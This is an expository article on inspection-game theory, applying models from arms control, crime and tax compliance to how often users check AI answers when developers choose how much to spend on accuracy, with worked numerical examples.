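# Inspection games and how much users check AI when developers choose its accuracy

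## What is an inspection game, and why is checking an AI answer one?

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a situation in which one party would gain by neglecting a duty, and another can check, with some effort or expense, whether it has done so. Examples include a tax office and a taxpayer, a ticket inspector and a passenger, or an international agency and a state that has signed an arms treaty. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, call the two sides the Inspectorate and the Operator, but most writers call them the inspector and the inspectee. The inspector has limited resources and can verify only part of what the inspectee does, and the inspectee knows this.

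A similar situation arises when a person decides whether to check an AI system's answer, while the firm behind the system decides how much to spend on making its answers accurate.

### Two players, four outcomes

In the simplest version, the inspectee chooses whether to comply or violate and the inspector chooses whether to inspect, each without seeing the other's choice. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) gives a small numerical example. In each cell, the first number is the inspectee's payoff and the second is the inspector's.

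| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Violate** | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| **Comply** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell in such a game is stable, because in each one a player would gain by switching while the other stays put. If the inspectee complies and nobody inspects, the inspectee can raise their payoff from 0 to 2 by violating. The inspector can then go from −2 to 1 by inspecting. Under inspection, the inspectee does better to comply, which moves them from −1 to 0. But inspecting someone who complies lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, so the inspector stops, and both players are back where they began. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calls this a circular preference structure, because the inspector wants to inspect only violators and the inspectee wants to violate only when nobody inspects.

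A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. None of the four cells is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of the children's game of matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always gain by turning over their own coin.

### Mixed strategies and how to read them

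An equilibrium does exist if the players can use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each option, rather than only pure strategies, which are fixed choices.

If the inspectee in the table violates one time in four, an inspector who always inspects gains 1 in a quarter of cases and loses 1 in the rest, an average of −0.5. An inspector who never inspects loses 2 in a quarter of cases, which also averages −0.5, so the inspector is indifferent. If the inspector inspects two times in three, violating brings the inspectee −1 in two-thirds of cases and 2 in the rest, an average of zero. Complying also brings zero, so the inspectee is indifferent too. Neither can gain by changing strategy, so this pair of rates is a Nash equilibrium. It is also the only one. If violations ran even slightly above one in four, the inspector would always inspect, and the inspectee would then do better to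 comply. If they ran slightly below, the inspector would never inspect, and the inspectee would then do better to violate every time.

Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, calls this the payoff-equating method. Each player's payoffs determine the other player's rate, which has odd consequences for anyone trying to raise the rate of checking or lower the rate of cheating.

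In a mixed strategy, a player's behaviour only has to look random to the other side, so Rasmusen gives little weight to the common objection that taxpayers and inspectors do not seem to roll dice. Some behaviour is also openly random, as when the US Internal Revenue Service picks some tax returns for audit by lot. Rasmusen is more concerned that an indifferent player has no reason to keep to the exact probability the equilibrium requires. If that player deviates even slightly, the other side will respond and the equilibrium collapses.

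Rasmusen gets around this by replacing the single player with a crowd. If a mixed strategy requires someone to look for work 20 percent of the time, the same equilibrium can consist of a population in which 20 percent always look for work and 80 percent never do, so nobody has to randomise. This leaves open why a particular person falls into one group, though Rasmusen suggests that individual traits outside the model could decide it. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, also treat the two probabilities as shares of a population, but they drop the assumption that players are rational. In their model, citizens and inspectors copy peers who are doing better, and the shares may circle around the equilibrium rates instead of settling at them.

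Either reading can apply to AI. Each person may check only some answers, or some people may check everything while others check nothing. A developer who sees only the overall share of checked answers could not tell which was happening.

### Origins in arms control

Inspection games came out of the Cold War. Melvin Dresher worked on them at RAND, an American research organisation. His *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Ordinary sampling theory was not enough, because the other side might have tampered with the population the inspector samples. Avenhaus and Krieger consider Dresher's problem probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. Kolokoltsov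 and Yang also credit a 1963 work by Kuhn.

Dresher's game runs over several periods, with fewer inspections than periods, and the violator can count the inspector's visits. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe it as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The smallest case has two nights and one patrol. Suppose the inspector scores 1 for catching the smuggler, 0 if the smuggler gets through, and one half if the smuggler never tries. If the inspector patrols on the first night, the second is unguarded. If not, the smuggler knows the patrol will come on the second night. By the method above, the inspector should patrol on the first night with probability one third, and the smuggler should try that night with the same probability.

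In that game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped this restriction. This matters because both an inspector and an inspectee may be worse off after a detected violation than if there had been no violation. In his version, one player has promised to perform a duty, and the other may check from time to time whether the promise is being kept. He also let the inspector commit to a mixed strategy by announcing it in advance, which changes the outcome.

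Research on inspection games then followed the arms control treaties. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) describe three periods. The test ban was the main concern until about 1968, the Non-Proliferation Treaty dominated until about 1985, and agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons came later. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear plants to make sure that no material is diverted to weapons. Its stated aims include deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. This is still the best-developed use of the theory, which has been applied less in other areas than the number of papers suggests. Avenhaus and Krieger, who have spent decades in the field, report finding no real applications of the customs models in the open literature, though they suspect that some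 exist and remain confidential.

The primary texts are Dresher's study, RAND research memorandum RM-2972, and Maschler's article in volume 13 of the *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly*. The standard survey, *Inspection Games* by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, first appeared as a discussion paper in 1995. The published version (2002) is chapter 51 of the *Handbook of Game Theory* and extends to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

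### The user and the developer

In the AI version, the inspector is the user, who receives an answer and may check it. The inspectee is the developer, the firm that chooses how much to spend on accuracy. High effort might mean a larger model, more computation per answer, or more testing before release. The user sees the answer but not the effort, and a low-effort answer can read as fluently as a high-effort one.

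The game uses six quantities and two rates. The dollar figures and percentages below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| k | Checking cost: what one check costs the user | $1 |
| L | Error loss: what an uncaught error costs the user | $50 |
| e_H | Error rate under high effort | 1% |
| e_L | Error rate under low effort | 10% |
| g | Effort saving: what the developer saves per answer by low effort | $0.02 |
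| F | Penalty: what the developer loses when a user catches an error | $1 |
| x | Low-effort rate: how often the developer chooses low effort | the developer's choice |
| y | Checking rate: the share of answers that users check | the users' choice |

The penalty F can be lost business, refunds, liability or damage to reputation. A user cannot impose a fine as a tax office can, so F depends on what users do after they find an error.

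A check costs k and saves the user L whenever the answer is wrong, so checking breaks even when the error rate equals k/L, the checking threshold. Here that is $1 divided by $50, or 2 percent. The payoffs per answer are as follows.

| | User checks | User does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | User: −k = −$1.00<br>Developer: −e_H × F = −$0.01 | User: −e_H × L = −$0.50<br>Developer: $0 |
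| **Low effort** | User: −k = −$1.00<br>Developer: g − e_L × F = −$0.08 | User: −e_L × L = −$5.00<br>Developer: g = +$0.02 |

Here too, the best responses form a cycle. If nobody checks, the developer gains two cents per answer from low effort, or $20,000 on a million answers, so it chooses low effort. An unchecked answer then costs the user $5.00 on average and a check costs $1.00, so users check. If everybody checks, low effort leaves the developer seven cents per answer worse off than high effort, so it switches back. Errors then fall to 1 percent and an unchecked answer costs only 50 cents on average, less than the $1.00 check, so users stop checking.

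The circle depends on two conditions. First, the checking threshold must lie between the two error rates, as 2 percent lies between 1 and 10 percent. Otherwise users would always check or never check, whatever the developer did. Second, the developer's saving from low effort must be positive but smaller than the extra penalties low effort brings when everyone checks. Here the saving is $0.02 and the extra penalties are $0.09. If the saving were larger than the penalties, the developer would choose low effort even if everyone checked.

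This table differs from the classical one because checking an answer reveals whether it is wrong, but not how much effort went into it. A classical inspector who visits during a violation finds it, while a user who checks a low-effort answer finds nothing wrong nine times out of ten. High effort also produces an occasional error, so a single error is only weak evidence of low effort.

### Does the comparison hold?

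Avenhaus and Krieger do not count inspection for quality control as an inspection game if the faults are random accidents and no adversary acts strategically. A user who faces a fixed error rate has an ordinary decision to make, and should check whenever the rate is above k/L. Checking becomes a game when the developer's spending on accuracy depends on how much users check, or on how much the developer expects them to.

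The running example contains both situations. The developer cannot reduce the error rate below 1 percent, so checking for those remaining errors is quality control. The developer does choose whether the rate is e_L or nine percentage points higher, at e_H, and the game is about that choice. Ishikawa and Fontanari recall that the political scientist George Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts to you as a fixed feature of the environment. If developers do react to users, a user who treats the AI's error rate as fixed makes this mistake. Whether developers react is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the payoff table.

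Avenhaus and Krieger also require that the inspectee be breaking a rule, an agreement or a treaty. A developer who cuts back on accuracy often breaks none of these. The closest classical case is Maschler's player who has made a promise, if a developer's claims about quality count as one. "Violation" is therefore usually too strong a word for the developer's behaviour, but the mathematics stays the same because it depends only on the order and size of the payoffs.

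### What the simple version leaves out

The game can treat the moves as simultaneous even though the developer does its work before the user reads the answer. The order makes no difference as long as the user cannot observe the developer's effort and the developer must choose that effort without knowing whether the user will check.

The assumption that players know the payoffs is stronger. Few users could say how much a developer saves per answer, and many could not say how much an error would harm them. The population reading makes this assumption easier to accept, because people who copy what has worked for others can move towards or around the equilibrium rates without knowing anyone's payoffs.

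In the table, a check always catches an error, just as von Stengel assumes that an inspection during a violation always detects it. Real inspections can miss violations or raise false alarms, and Avenhaus and Krieger discuss both possibilities at length. If a user's checks caught only 80 percent of errors, the checking threshold in the running example would rise from 2 to 2.5 percent, and the developer's expected penalty for low effort when the user checks every answer would fall from ten cents to eight.

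The developer also pays only when a check catches an error. In practice, a user who loses $50 may well find out why, and may complain or leave without having checked anything. If the developer lost enough money this way, low effort would no longer be profitable even if users never checked.

Finally, the table covers only users who have already decided to use the AI. It leaves out the AI's benefits to them because these are the same in all four cells and so don't affect any comparison. This omission doesn't matter for people who value an answer at more than $1 above their next-best alternative, since they can always limit their costs to $1 by checking. Others might do better to stop using the AI, an option the table doesn't include.

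## Why does the rate of checking depend on the developer's payoffs?

In the mixed-strategy equilibrium of the running example, the checking rate must make high and low effort equally profitable for the developer, so it depends on what the developer saves and loses by choosing low effort. How often answers are wrong depends on what users pay for a check and what they lose from an error.

### Deriving the two rates

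Users are indifferent between checking and not checking at the checking threshold,

e = k/L,

which is 2 percent in the running example. The developer produces that error rate by choosing low effort some of the time. If it does so at rate x, the overall error rate is

e = x × e_L + (1 − x) × e_H = e_H + x × (e_L − e_H).

Setting this equal to k/L and solving for x gives

x = (k/L − e_H) / (e_L − e_H) = (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.10 − 0.01) = 1/9, or about 11 percent.

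Under high effort, the developer's penalties average y × e_H × F per answer. Under low effort they average y × e_L × F, but the developer saves g. The two are equally profitable when

−y × e_H × F = g − y × e_L × F.

Moving the penalties to one side gives y × (e_L − e_H) × F = g, and so

y = g / ((e_L − e_H) × F) = 0.02 / (0.09 × 1), or about 22 percent.

Out of a million answers, 20,000 are wrong. Users check about 222,000 answers, catch 4,400 of the errors, and miss the other 15,600. The checks cost $222,000 and the missed errors cost $778,000, for a total of $1 million. At the same error rate, checking every answer or checking none would also cost users $1 million.

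### Changing one input at a time

The formula for y contains neither k nor L, and the formula for e contains neither g nor F. Changing one side's payoffs therefore often has the unexpected effect of changing the other side's behavior instead of its own.

| Change | Checking rate | Error rate | Low-effort rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (running example) | 22% | 2% | 11% |
| Checking cost doubles to $2 | 22% | 4% | 33% |
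| Error loss halves to $25 | 22% | 4% | 33% |
| Effort saving doubles to $0.04 | 44% | 2% | 11% |
| Penalty doubles to $2 | 11% | 2% | 11% |
| A check catches only half of all errors | 44% | 4% | 33% |

When checks become more expensive, users check less, but only at first. At an error rate of 2 percent, a $2 check isn't worth its price, so users stop checking. Low effort then becomes profitable for the developer, and errors rise. Once the error rate reaches 4 percent, a check is worth its price again, and the checking rate that keeps the developer at that error rate is still 22 percent. Similarly, a tool that cut the cost of a check to 75 cents would lower the error rate to 1.5 percent and leave the checking rate unchanged.

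Doubling the penalty halves the rate of checking but doesn't change the error rate. Users catch about 2,200 of the 20,000 errors in a million answers, so about 17,800 go uncaught instead of 15,600. Neither users nor the developer are worse off, because users save on checks exactly what they lose to the additional uncaught errors, and the developer pays twice the penalty half as often. But the additional uncaught errors also harm people outside the game, such as clients who rely on the user's work.

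A check that misses some errors affects both formulas. If d is the share of errors that a check catches, the formulas become

e = k / (d × L) and y = g / (d × (e_L − e_H) × F).

When d is one half, users check 44 percent of answers, twice as many as before, but still receive twice as many wrong answers. A high checking rate is therefore not evidence that answers are reliable. This calculation assumes that users are equally good at spotting errors under both effort levels. If low effort produced more obvious mistakes, less checking would be enough to deter it.

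### Where the formulas fail

When the two conditions for the circle of best responses don't hold, the equilibrium is in pure strategies and the formulas give impossible numbers, such as a checking rate above 100 percent. Each row of the next table changes one thing in the running example.

| Condition | In the running example | Users | Developer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k/L is above e_L | A check costs more than $5 | Never check | Low effort | 10% |
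| k/L is below e_H | A check costs less than $0.50 | Always check | High effort | 1% |
| g is above (e_L − e_H) × F | The penalty is below $0.22 | Always check | Low effort | 10% |
| g is below zero | Low effort saves nothing | Never check | High effort | 1% |

When the penalty is too small, users check everything because one answer in ten is wrong, and the developer accepts being caught because low effort is still more profitable. Raising the penalty from 20 to 25 cents lowers the error rate from 10 percent to 2 percent and the checking rate from 100 percent to 89 percent. Larger penalties don't reduce errors any further, so the penalty affects accuracy only up to the level at which the threat of checking starts to deter low effort.

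Errors discovered without a check set another limit. In the running example, if the developer lost F on more than 22 percent of unchecked errors, the error rate would fall to 1 percent and nobody would want to check.

### Nobody aims at 22 percent

Users have no reason to want the developer to be indifferent, so the derivation should not be read as saying that they choose 22 percent for that purpose. Chiarini and Marzano (2016) make a similar point about a game between a taxpayer and a tax agency in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*. With that motive, each player would be randomising only to keep the other in equilibrium, which neither has any reason to want.

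The game theorist John Harsanyi addressed this problem in 1973 by supposing that players differ in small ways that their opponents can't see, so that almost every player has a definite best choice. Rasmusen (1992), in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky*, illustrates this with American football. Some team captains slightly dislike passing the ball because the crowd then admires the receivers instead of them. Each captain firmly prefers either passing or running, but the defending team can't tell which kind of captain it faces, so the plays look random.

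In the running example, suppose that the cost of a check is spread evenly across users between 95 cents and $1.05. The developer is still indifferent only when 22 percent of answers are checked. If all users ask equally many questions, the 22 percent who check are those with the lowest costs, below about 97 cents. The equilibrium error rate is therefore 1.94 percent, the rate at which a 97-cent check breaks even. At that rate, users with costs below the cut-off strictly prefer to check, and those above it strictly prefer not to. As the spread of costs narrows, the error rate approaches 2 percent.

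None of these users needs to know what the developer saves or risks. If more than 22 percent of them checked, high effort would be more profitable for the developer, errors would become rarer, and the users for whom checking was barely worthwhile would stop. This pressure ends only when the two rates leave both sides indifferent. On the developer's side, small differences in the effort saving, for example between one kind of question and another, could have the same effect as the differences between users.

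### Tsebelis and the economics of crime

This result caused a long dispute in political science after *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) applied it to crime. Tsebelis described the mistake of treating another person's choices as fixed odds as the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, because it doesn't depend on how many people go out. But a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting the police as given, because police have reason to patrol when drivers speed and to relax when they don't.

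Tsebelis directed this argument at the economic approach to crime that Gary Becker founded in 1968. In Becker's approach, a would-be offender weighs the gain from an offence against the penalty and the probability of detection, so a higher penalty means less crime. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) sums up Becker's advice as setting the highest possible penalties and the lowest possible probability of detection.

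In the running example, suppose users check 15 percent of answers regardless of the error rate. Low effort saves the developer 2 cents per answer and adds 1.35 cents in penalties, so the developer chooses low effort. Doubling the penalty raises the added penalties to 2.7 cents, so the developer switches to high effort and errors fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. This is Becker's conclusion, and it is correct as long as the checking rate stays fixed. If users instead adjust their checking to the error rate, doubling the penalty reduces checking and leaves errors at 2 percent.

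Tsebelis derives the general version from a table that gives the public and the police four possible payoffs each. He finds that the rate of offending depends only on the payoffs of the police, and the rate of policing only on those of the public. Higher fines therefore lead to less policing and the same amount of crime. Rewards for obeying the law, such as welfare programmes that make crime less attractive, have the same effect. He accepts that either measure may reduce crime in the short run, before the police adjust. In a later article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) concludes that a government wishing to reduce crime should change the payoffs of the police. For AI, the equivalent would be to make checking easier or to make users bear more of the harm from errors.

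Tsebelis also extends the argument to regulated industries, economic sanctions and hierarchies. He suggests that superiors will raise both rewards and penalties for their subordinates, since this allows them to monitor less. In his payoff table, however, these changes leave the superior's average payoff at equilibrium the same, just as doubling the penalty left the users' costs the same, so superiors would need some other reason to prefer less monitoring.

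Tsebelis had weak evidence for his claim about crime. He counts as indirect support a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that existing studies could neither confirm that penalties deter crime nor measure how much. But failing to confirm an effect doesn't show that there is none, and Tsebelis himself mentions that legislators may toughen penalties when crime rises, which could hide a deterrent effect in the data. Laboratory experiments offer a cleaner test, and *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports some that were run later.

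### Can the inspector refuse to relax?

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, named Tsebelis's claim the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition" and argued that it fails when the policy-maker moves first. In their version, as Franckx describes it, the police announce a policy and keep to it even when they would later do better to relax it. Tsebelis had argued that his claim holds even when the police move first, because if they patrolled more than the equilibrium rate required, the public would stop offending and the police would then want to cut back. The two sides disagree about whether the police can commit to a policy that later stops being worthwhile for them.

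Tullock (1995) makes a related objection in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*. He says Tsebelis's argument might work if the police were unsupervised, but they are not. The objection is weaker for private users of AI, because nobody supervises their checking. At an error rate of 1 percent, each check would cost them $1 and save them 50 cents on average. Staff whose employer requires them to check are closer to the police in Tullock's objection.

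The common-sense view can fail even when the inspector moves first. In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) analyses this version of the game and finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more offences. If that is right, Tsebelis's advice to change the payoffs of the police could backfire in the situation his critics consider more realistic.

### More than two options

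Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also argued that, even when both sides move at once, the proposition holds only if the options are separate and the changes in payoffs are small enough. Franckx reports their analogy of a shopper who finds apples too expensive. If the price falls but the shop sells apples only in lots of fifty, the shopper may still buy none, but might buy two or three if they were sold singly. When offenders and police can adjust their behaviour by degrees, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen find equilibria in which nobody randomises and penalties do affect crime. This raises the question of whether the proposition holds for a developer that can adjust accuracy by degrees.

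In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) replied with two new models, one in which each side is uncertain about the other and one in which the players have several strategies. Both reproduced his original result. According to Franckx, Tsebelis attributed Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's findings to the non-linear payoffs they had used. Franckx considers the reply credible and set out to discover why the two sides disagreed.

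In Franckx's own model, a firm chooses among several levels of spending on something like pollution control, and each shortfall carries its own fine. Inspectors gain more from catching a large shortfall than a small one. In a mixed equilibrium, the firm can alternate between two levels of spending, and an inspection is worth its cost only at the lower level. The fines determine which two levels the firm uses, but how often it uses each depends only on the inspectors' costs and benefits. A small change in the fines therefore affects only the inspection rate, as Tsebelis claimed. A change large enough to move the firm to a different pair of levels also affects its behaviour, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen claimed.

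The developer in the running example is assumed to have only two effort levels, so there is no other pair to move to, and any penalty above 22 cents leaves the error rate at 2 percent. The result depends a good deal on that assumption.

### Repeated games and additional players

In the earlier *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argues that the game should be repeated rather than played once, while Ordeshook argues that it needs more than two players and accuses Tsebelis of technical errors. Tsebelis defends his analysis in the same article.

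The running example already allows for repetition in one respect, because F includes business that the developer loses later. But in a repeated game users could also base their response on the past, for instance by staying away for a year after a bad month, and a fixed penalty can't represent that. However, Rasmusen notes that in the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other, a huge variety of outcomes can be equilibria. If the same is true here, Bianco's objection weakens Tsebelis's conclusion without offering a definite alternative.

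In *Crime and Punishment*, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) conclude that a change in one player's payoffs changes that player's own behaviour in some mixed equilibria but not in others, depending on how the player is linked to others in a similar position. With AI, developers are linked to their rivals if a customer who catches an error can switch to another developer, and users are linked to each other if one user's check spares others the same mistake.

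Spengler (2012), in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, models a briber, an official who may or may not return the favour, and an inspector. When all three randomise between their options, a higher penalty for officials who return favours reduces completed corruption, but a higher penalty for bribers increases it. The inspection rate can't fall in response to the higher penalty on bribers, because it has to keep the official indifferent between returning the favour and not. Instead, the official must return favours more often to keep the briber willing to bribe. Bribes become rarer, but the official returns the favour so much more often that completed corruption rises. Many AI answers also depend on two firms, one that trains the model and one that builds a product on it. Spengler's game has different payoffs, but its result is a reason not to assume that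 a penalty has the same effect whichever firm pays it.

### When the penalty goes to the person who checks

In Tsebelis's game, a higher fine hurts the offender but doesn't benefit the police. Chiarini and Marzano consider this unrealistic and give tax evasion as a counterexample. An evader who is caught pays the agency the tax due, T, plus a fine of d times that tax. Each audit costs the agency c. The agency is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the rate of evasion is c / (T × (1 + d)), and the taxpayer is indifferent between evading and paying when the rate of auditing is 1 / (1 + d). Suppose the tax due is $1,000 and an audit costs $300. With a fine of 50 percent, taxpayers evade 20 percent of the time and the agency audits 67 percent of the time. If the fine rises to 100 percent, evasion falls to 15 percent and auditing falls to 50 percent.

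The penalty reduces evasion here because it makes each successful audit more valuable to the agency. Chiarini and Marzano make the broader claim that payoffs in crime games can't be independent. Their example doesn't establish that, since it works only when the inspector benefits from the fine. Franckx, for example, assumes that inspectors never receive the fines.

When a user catches an error, most of what the developer loses, such as future business and reputation, doesn't go to that user. A refund does, but even if the developer's whole $1 penalty were a refund, the equilibrium error rate would fall only from 2 percent to 1.96 percent, because $1 is small compared with the $50 the error would have cost the user.

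Suppose the developer replaced the $1 penalty with a $25 bounty for every error that users reported. Catching an error would then be worth $75 to the user, so a check would break even at an error rate of 1.33 percent. The checking rate would fall to about 0.9 percent, since the developer would have much more to lose from each error that users caught. Users' average cost per answer would fall from $1 to 67 cents. If the bounty rose above $50, checking would be worthwhile even at the 1 percent error rate that high effort produces, and users would check every answer.

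## What changes when accuracy is a matter of degree and users differ?

In the AI version of the result that Tsebelis applied to crime, penalties on the developer don't affect the error rate, and users' own costs don't affect how much they check. Each of these claims depends on a simplification in the running example, where the developer has only two levels of effort and every user has the same checking threshold of 2 percent. But a real developer can test a model for one more week or use slightly more computation on each answer, and a check that is worthwhile for a lawyer may not be for someone looking up a film.

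### A developer that can choose any error rate

Suppose the developer can choose any error rate e at a cost of C(e) per answer, and that further improvements become more expensive as e falls. A simple curve with this property is

C(e) = $0.0001 / e.

Achieving an error rate of 10 percent then costs a tenth of a cent per answer, 2 percent costs half a cent, and 1 percent costs a full cent. This cost curve is invented, like the other figures in the running example, and the rates that follow from it are calculated from the model, not measured.

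The developer also pays F for each error that users catch, so its total cost per answer is C(e) + y × e × F. This is lowest when preventing one more error costs exactly as much as it saves in expected penalties:

−C′(e) = y × F.

The left-hand side is the negative of the cost curve's slope, here 0.0001/e². At an error rate of 2 percent, it is 25 cents per error prevented.

Users are in the same position as before, so the error rate still settles at k/L, or 2 percent. Putting this into the developer's condition gives the checking rate:

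y = −C′(k/L) / F = 0.25 / 1 = 25 percent.

The developer now strictly prefers an error rate of 2 percent, and only the users are indifferent. It therefore produces that error rate all the time instead of alternating between good and bad work.

The users' checking cost now appears in the formula for y. If a check costs $2 instead of $1, errors rise to 4 percent, as they did with two effort levels. But at 4 percent, preventing one more error costs the developer only 6.25 cents, so a checking rate of 6.25 percent is enough to make the developer prevent it. Checking falls by three-quarters, whereas with two effort levels it didn't change. A tool that cut the cost of a check to 75 cents would lower errors to 1.5 percent and raise checking to 44 percent.

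Penalties still have no effect on errors. Doubling the penalty F halves checking to 12.5 percent but leaves errors at 2 percent, and halving the cost of accuracy does the same. The first half of the classical result therefore still holds when accuracy is a matter of degree, but the second half does not.

When the cost of a check doubles, the developer gains much less than its users lose. Users' average cost per answer rises from $1 to $2, while the developer's total cost falls from one cent to half a cent.

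### Why two effort levels gave a different answer

With two effort levels, low effort saves 2 cents per answer and adds nine errors per hundred answers, so preventing an error costs about 22 cents. A developer that changes how often it uses low effort moves along a straight line between the two levels, where this cost stays the same. Users' costs determine where on the line the developer ends up, but its position doesn't affect the checking rate. On a curve, the position does affect the checking rate, because the cost of preventing one more error changes from point to point. The more sharply the cost curve bends, the more checking responds to the cost of a check.

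A developer with several separate levels falls between these cases. Suppose it can choose only error rates of 1, 3 or 5 percent, at the costs given by the curve above. If the checking threshold is between 1 and 3 percent, the developer alternates between those two levels and users check 33 percent of answers. If the threshold is between 3 and 5 percent, the developer alternates between the upper two levels and users check about 7 percent. Raising the cost of a check from $1 to $1.40 therefore leaves checking unchanged, but raising it to $2 cuts checking by four-fifths. This fits Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's conditions that the options be separate and the changes in payoffs small. With more levels, the steps shrink until they are indistinguishable from the curve.

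Even a developer with only two effort levels can face a gradual trade-off between cost and accuracy if its questions differ. Suppose the savings from low effort are spread evenly from 0 to 4 cents across questions, and users can't tell which kind they have asked. The developer will cut effort first where it saves most. Users then check 40 percent of answers when a check costs $1 and 30 percent when it costs $2.

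### Users with different checking thresholds

Now return to two effort levels and let the users differ instead. Suppose their checking thresholds range evenly from 0 to 10 percent. At the bottom are people who can check almost for free, such as a programmer with a set of automatic tests, or who would lose a fortune from an error. At the top are people for whom a check is slow or an error hardly matters. Each user checks if their threshold is below the error rate, so the share who check is

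y = e / 0.10 = 10 × e.

The developer is still indifferent between high and low effort only when users check 22 percent of answers. For 22 percent of users to find checking worthwhile, the error rate must be 2.2 percent.

Doubling the penalty halves the necessary checking to 11 percent, as before, but it now also halves the error rate to 1.1 percent. The first users to stop checking are those for whom it was barely worthwhile. The rest have lower thresholds, so they keep checking at error rates that would have led the others to stop. If everyone's checking costs double instead, thresholds range from 0 to 20 percent, checking stays at 22 percent and errors rise to 4.4 percent. The classical result therefore still holds for checking costs but not for the penalty, which now affects errors as well as checking.

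With these differing users, errors fall steadily from 10 percent to 1 percent as the penalty rises from 22 cents to $2.22, whereas with identical users any penalty above 22 cents left errors at 2 percent. Above $2.22 the developer always chooses high effort, but 10 percent of users keep checking because the remaining 1 percent of errors still makes checking worthwhile for them. Identical users with a threshold of 2 percent would all have stopped checking at that error rate.

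The penalty reduces errors here even though users receive none of it, unlike the tax agency in the example from Chiarini and Marzano.

The calculation also applies to a single user whose questions vary in importance, as long as the developer can't tell which ones are important. The result is similar if users are identical but can choose how thoroughly to check, from a quick look to a full search for sources. They check more thoroughly when errors are more common, so the share of errors they catch rises gradually instead of jumping from none to all.

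### Purification and the size of the differences

Harsanyi's explanation of why an indifferent player would keep to the right probabilities also involved a spread of thresholds, but that spread left the classical result almost unchanged. The two cases differ only in how much the users' thresholds vary.

Harsanyi (1973) proved the purification theorem in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*. As the hidden differences between players shrink towards zero, the share of players choosing each option approaches the probabilities in the original mixed equilibrium. The theorem covers almost all games in which each player has a limited number of options and moves once, provided the differences are independent across players. In repeated games, some mixed equilibria can't be reached this way.

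In the earlier example, checking costs ranged from 95 cents to $1.05, and the error rate was 1.94 percent. Doubling the penalty there lowers the error rate only to 1.92 percent. When thresholds range from 0 to 10 percent, doubling the penalty halves the error rate. In both cases, the penalty determines how many users check, and the error rate equals the threshold of the last user who still checks. When thresholds are almost identical, a change in how many users check therefore barely changes the error rate.

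Tsebelis used a version of this argument to defend his equilibrium. He suggested that different police officers meet different members of the public, and that their behaviour approaches the predicted rates as the differences between them shrink towards zero. This supports his conclusion about penalties only when the differences are small. His result also held in a later model where both sides were uncertain, so uncertainty does not always overturn it. But there is little reason to expect AI users' thresholds to be close together, since people may use the same system for legal filings and dinner recipes.

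### The tax-compliance game

Tax researchers faced both complications decades ago. In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) objected that economists treated the chance of an audit as fixed, and they made the US Internal Revenue Service a player in the game. Their approach became a standard one, and game-theory models are one of the two classes of tax-enforcement theory that McCubbin reviews in a US Treasury working paper.

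In the basic model, each taxpayer has either a high or a low income and reports either one. The agency sees the report but not the income, and decides whether to audit. It has no reason to audit anyone who reports a high income, so it only has to choose how often to audit low reports. Some taxpayers are "habitual compliers", who report honestly whatever the incentives, and the rest evade when it pays.

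Suppose half of taxpayers have high incomes, half of those high earners habitually comply, evasion saves $1,000, the fine is $500 and an audit costs $300. If taxpayers are indifferent to risk, the formulas of Graetz and colleagues imply that the agency audits 67 percent of low reports and that half of the high earners who are willing to evade do so. Evaders then make up 12.5 percent of all taxpayers. If an audit costs $400, evaders rise to 18.2 percent while the audit rate for low reports stays at 67 percent, as in the classical result. But because more people now report low incomes, the agency carries out more audits in total, even though each one is more expensive.

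Habitual compliers do not affect total evasion as long as enough other taxpayers are willing to evade. If the habitual compliers all became willing to evade, the share of willing high earners who evade would fall from 50 to 25 percent, and evaders would still make up 12.5 percent of taxpayers. With these figures, if fewer than a quarter of taxpayers were willing to evade, audits would not be worth their cost. The agency would stop auditing, and every high earner willing to evade would do so.

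The same reasoning applies to users with fixed habits. In the running example with two effort levels, suppose half of users never check, whatever the error rate, and the others have a threshold of 2 percent. The others then check 44 percent of their answers instead of 22 percent, and the overall checking rate and error rate don't change. But if more than 78 percent of users never check, the rest can't make up for them even by checking everything, so the developer always chooses low effort and errors rise to 10 percent. Differences between users make penalties effective only if those differences affect which users stop checking as errors become rarer.

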